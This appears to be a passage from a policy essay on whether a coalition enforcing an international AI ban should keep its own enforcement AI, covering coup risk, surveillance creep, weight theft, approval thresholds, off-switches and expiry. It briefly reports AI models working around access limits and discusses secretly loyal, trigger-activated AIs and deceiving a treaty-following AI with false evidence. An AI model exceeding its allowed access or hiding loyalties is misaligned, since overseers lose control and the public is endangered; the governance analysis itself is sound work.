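Those rivals would probably have similarly capable models to defend themselves with if there were no ban, but under a ban they might have to train one first. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a country with 100,000 H100s about a month, if it still had the code, data and staff, and if the host did not use the AI to stop it. The same run would take about 500 years with only the 16 chips allowed outside monitored sites.

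Large data centres in several countries would therefore give some protection against seizure, much as dispersed nuclear plants would have done under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. They would also let each of those countries break out of the agreement quickly.

### A small group inside the authority

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whom even dictators have needed. Those people can refuse to cooperate, so replacing them might let a few people seize power.

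Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them and not to the law. An enforcement AI that obeyed every order from the head of the authority would carry out illegal ones too. Somebody could also train an AI that appears to serve the authority but is secretly loyal to someone else. Or a small group could have sole access to an AI with abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

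A ban that retained an AI for enforcement would make sole access to it official policy. Anyone plotting to misuse it could already have access through their job, as did the scientist the US government blames for the 2001 anthrax letters.

Hacking alone does not give anyone control of a country. Somebody also has to hold buildings and arrest opponents, and an international authority has no army. Plotters inside it would probably need a government or a general as a partner, at least until robots could replace soldiers. They would also have to remove most of the human checks on the AI, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to act for itself.

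### From AI violations to general surveillance

An enforcement AI's mandate could widen without anyone plotting it. To find hidden projects, the AI might search electricity records, shipping data and communications. Its operators could change the search to look for dissidents or tax evaders.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers. Such tracking could spread well beyond the leading AI companies, which they estimate employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also estimate that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, the main hardware companies employ about a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Expanding a watch list from the leading companies' technical staff to 10 million people would make it 2,000 times as long.

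Each extension of enforcement powers could have a good reason. As training methods improve, smaller clusters and less specialised people become dangerous. The Director-General's 30-day emergency power over the training limits also covers the definition of restricted research. A ban lasting decades would give officials many occasions to ask for more powers, and the public would have no comparable AI to check what officials were doing.

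### Theft of the model

A thief would need a copy of the model's parameters, also called weights, and enough chips to run it. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights over a connection of 25 gigabits per second would take about five minutes. If engineers limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, it would take about three months. This cheap precaution would help, but it would not stop an employee who walked out with the weights on a disk.

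If someone stole the model, the coalition would still have its own copy, so its defenders would have an equally capable model. A ban would also make it harder for the thief to find enough chips to run many copies or train a better version. But the ban would make the stolen file more valuable, because potential victims outside the coalition would have nothing comparable. A few thieves could also share the file with everyone else, and the coalition could not take it back.

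### Whether unrestricted development concentrates more power

Scher and colleagues reply that the risk of authoritarian rule is far greater without a ban. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would give governments time to create better institutions before anyone had such power.

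Competition could erode democracy even if nobody pulled far ahead, according to a 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence, in which many states would hold the power to halt dangerous AI projects. States would face pressure to replace officials, soldiers and workers with AI because human decisions would slow them down. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them.

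These are good arguments for a ban but weaker ones for a retained AI. If the coalition built a superintelligence to enforce the ban, a handful of people might control that too. Unrestricted development might also leave several companies with comparable systems, at least for a while, whereas a successful ban would hold back the coalition's competitors. A ban enforced with chip controls and inspectors would avoid both dangers as long as those methods worked.

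### Limiting what the AI will do

The simplest safeguard is to keep an AI that can do little harm. A model that only reads training code would be almost useless to a coup plotter. This safeguard does not work for an AI built for cyberattacks, because the skills needed to break into a hidden data centre can also be used against a parliament or a newspaper.

Engineers could instead try to limit which orders the AI accepts. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The treaty could forbid the agents to support coups or attack critical infrastructure. An enforcement AI of this kind should refuse to break into an opposition party's computers, whoever gave the order.

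Such agents might also make a treaty easier to negotiate. States often resist monitoring that could expose their secrets. If they could verify that a rival's agents would refuse illegal orders, they would have less need to see the orders.

The risk of misuse would depend heavily on who decided what the treaty meant and which facts were true. MIRI's draft allows protective action when there is "credible evidence" of a violation and the response is "necessary and proportionate". Plotters could give the AI false evidence of an illegal cluster in a rival's headquarters, and it might attack while following the treaty exactly. *Treaty-Following AI* considers special rules of interpretation and bodies to settle disputes, but a tribunal would take time to rule, and the coalition may want the AI mainly for its speed.

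A government could also show inspectors the treaty-following model and run a retrained copy elsewhere. The restriction might fail even without deception, as when Anthropic's models worked around limits on their access in 2026. The paper presents its idea as promising only if researchers and governments can solve the remaining technical, legal and political problems.

### How many approvals to require

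Joint authorisation requires several parties to approve an operation before the AI can act. Each additional approval makes abuse harder, but it also lets another party block legitimate enforcement.

Suppose five states decide independently whether to approve an operation, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one and an 80 per cent chance of approving a legitimate one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that abuse goes ahead | Chance that legitimate action fails |
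|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three approvals looks like a reasonable compromise if the five governments decide independently, because requiring all five prevents very little additional abuse and blocks most legitimate action. But real governments do not decide independently. If three of the five are close allies, they may vote as a bloc, and the chance of abuse under a three-vote rule would be much nearer to 10 per cent than to 0.9 per cent.

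With two holders, the rule can require either both approvals or only one. With the same chances, requiring both would let 1 per cent of abusive operations go ahead but block 36 per cent of legitimate ones. Requiring only one would block 4 per cent of legitimate operations but let 19 per cent of abusive ones go ahead.

### When China or the United States is the suspect

Suppose the coalition has an enforcement AI that it can use only with consent from both the United States and China, and American intelligence finds signs of a hidden Chinese data centre. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would first raise its concern formally. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. In those five days, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent use could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times the normal limit for a training run.

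If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for one, but the council decides by consensus, so China could block it. China could also withhold its consent to use the AI. If the roles were reversed, the United States could do the same. The AI could therefore never act against the two governments most capable of building superintelligence.

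The United States could still impose sanctions or act alone under Article XII, so China's veto would not end enforcement altogether. But this option makes the shared AI irrelevant in the most important case, and it gives each government a reason to keep a private enforcement AI that it can use without anyone else's consent.

In a council of two, removing the suspect's vote would let the accuser decide alone, and a government could then invent a violation to gain control of the AI. The council could add other countries and let three of five members approve an operation, but the United States and China would have to accept that others might authorise an attack on them. The Soviet Union rejected a weaker version of that demand in the Baruch Plan.

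A better rule would make inspections harder to block than attacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure, lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Their draft reverses this by requiring consensus to start one. Under the original rule, a suspect could not block an inspection with its own vote, and shutting the inspectors out would itself be a violation. The two governments could still keep their vetoes over using the AI to attack.

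### Several holders and halting powers held by states

Giving full copies of the AI to several states would prevent a monopoly, but any of them could misuse its copy. The coalition could instead encrypt the model and divide the key so that, for example, three of five states had to combine their parts to run it. A government that seized one site, or a thief who copied one file, could not use the model. This protection would lapse whenever the model was running, because it has to be decrypted in somebody's data centre to run.

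Off-switches let states stop the AI after it has started. In the 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing power at a few secure sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. The organisation could use its own advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as improving defences. It could also punish violators by restricting their access to AI models or computing power, and harsher penalties would require more votes.

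The proposal aims to ensure that capturing the organisation would not be enough to control its AI. About 30 per cent of the member states, acting together, could switch off chips remotely, even against the organisation's wishes. In an extreme case, a single state could bomb a site. The organisation would build its sites far from any city to limit casualties.

The effect of the 30 per cent rule depends on the number of members. With 100 members, 30 would have to agree, but with ten, a violator and two allies could switch off the computers running an enforcement AI. With only two members, either could act alone. An off-switch is in effect a veto that a state can use after an operation begins, so it has the same drawback as any other veto. The proposal suggests that the threshold could exceed 50 per cent, which would make it harder to obstruct enforcement but also harder to stop a captured organisation.

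Military strikes are a doubtful last resort because few governments would bomb a site in a nuclear-armed country, and an AI skilled at cyberattacks might disrupt the strike. Neither strikes nor off-switches would stop stolen copies running on other chips. The proposal addresses a weakness in MIRI's draft, which gives two governments nearly all the formal power. However, it would also gather most of the world's computing power in one organisation, so anyone who captured that organisation would gain much more.

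Scher and colleagues mention a simpler version for their own agreement, in which the United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's declared data centres, so that neither could leave the agreement and race ahead with those chips. The switches would work without a vote, but not against a hidden cluster. They would also give each country a weapon against the other's economy, which might depend on those data centres for ordinary business.

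### Inspecting the enforcer

Inspectors could check what the AI had done by reading its activity logs. Operators should not be able to alter these logs, so several states could each keep a copy that updates as the AI works. If the AI broke into a newspaper's servers, someone outside the authority would then have evidence of it.

Checking the AI itself would be much harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, but such a loyalty might affect a model's behavior only when the model received a particular signal. Inspectors could examine the model's training data and the records of who had changed it. They would need close access to test it thoroughly, but then more people would be able to steal it or tamper with it.

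Under MIRI's draft, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Members must also protect and offer asylum to whistleblowers who report violations, and any member may complain that another has misused protective actions. These rules would help the United States and China catch each other's abuses. They would help a small country that suspected both much less, because it would receive only what those two governments chose to share, and either could block a finding by the council.

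### When the exemption should end

An expiry date would force the coalition to justify the AI again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a ban itself should end, and distinguishes relaxing the limits, for example by allowing more computing power for training, from ending the agreement altogether. None of the treaties Finke surveys defines an achievement that would end it. They mostly set time limits or let individual members withdraw.

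Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After an extraordinary event, a member could also withdraw by giving four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

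Finke acknowledges that under a fixed term, developers could spend the last months of the ban preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety would track the danger more closely, but members would find it harder to agree on whether they had met it. Finke also considers ending or relaxing the ban once a global AI project exists, but warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any single member.

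Finke's conditions concern the ban, not an AI kept to enforce it, and the exemption for that AI should be easier to end than the ban. If the ban lapses because its members cannot agree, a dangerous race may begin, whereas if the exemption lapses, the coalition loses a tool but can still use inspectors and chip controls. It would therefore make sense to let the exemption expire unless most members renewed it, perhaps every year.

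The authority that runs the AI should not be the main source of evidence for renewal. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause AI incidents. An enforcement authority would have a similar motive, and its AI might be good at causing such incidents. Expiry would also be hard to verify, since deleting one copy does not prove that nobody has another. A file is much easier to hide than the CIA's shellfish toxin, which went unnoticed for five years.

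### Political positions in November 2026

A public dispute in November 2026 showed how sensitive the idea of giving AI authority over people had become. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security.

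*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival chief executives of using slogans.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

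These statements suggest that few would publicly defend an enforcement AI with the power to act alone. They are weak evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty, because the companies are competitors protecting their reputations and the British plan is only a proposal. Enforcement also remains a difficult case under the distinction Castro sees Amodei making between whether machines should govern people and how much work they may do on their own. Disabling a data centre could count as work, but deciding that a country has broken a treaty is closer to governing.

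Human control would also do little by itself to prevent misuse, because a president who seized the AI and personally approved every attack would still be a human in control. The independent checks in the British proposal would be more relevant to that danger, but only if the people doing them did not answer to the president.
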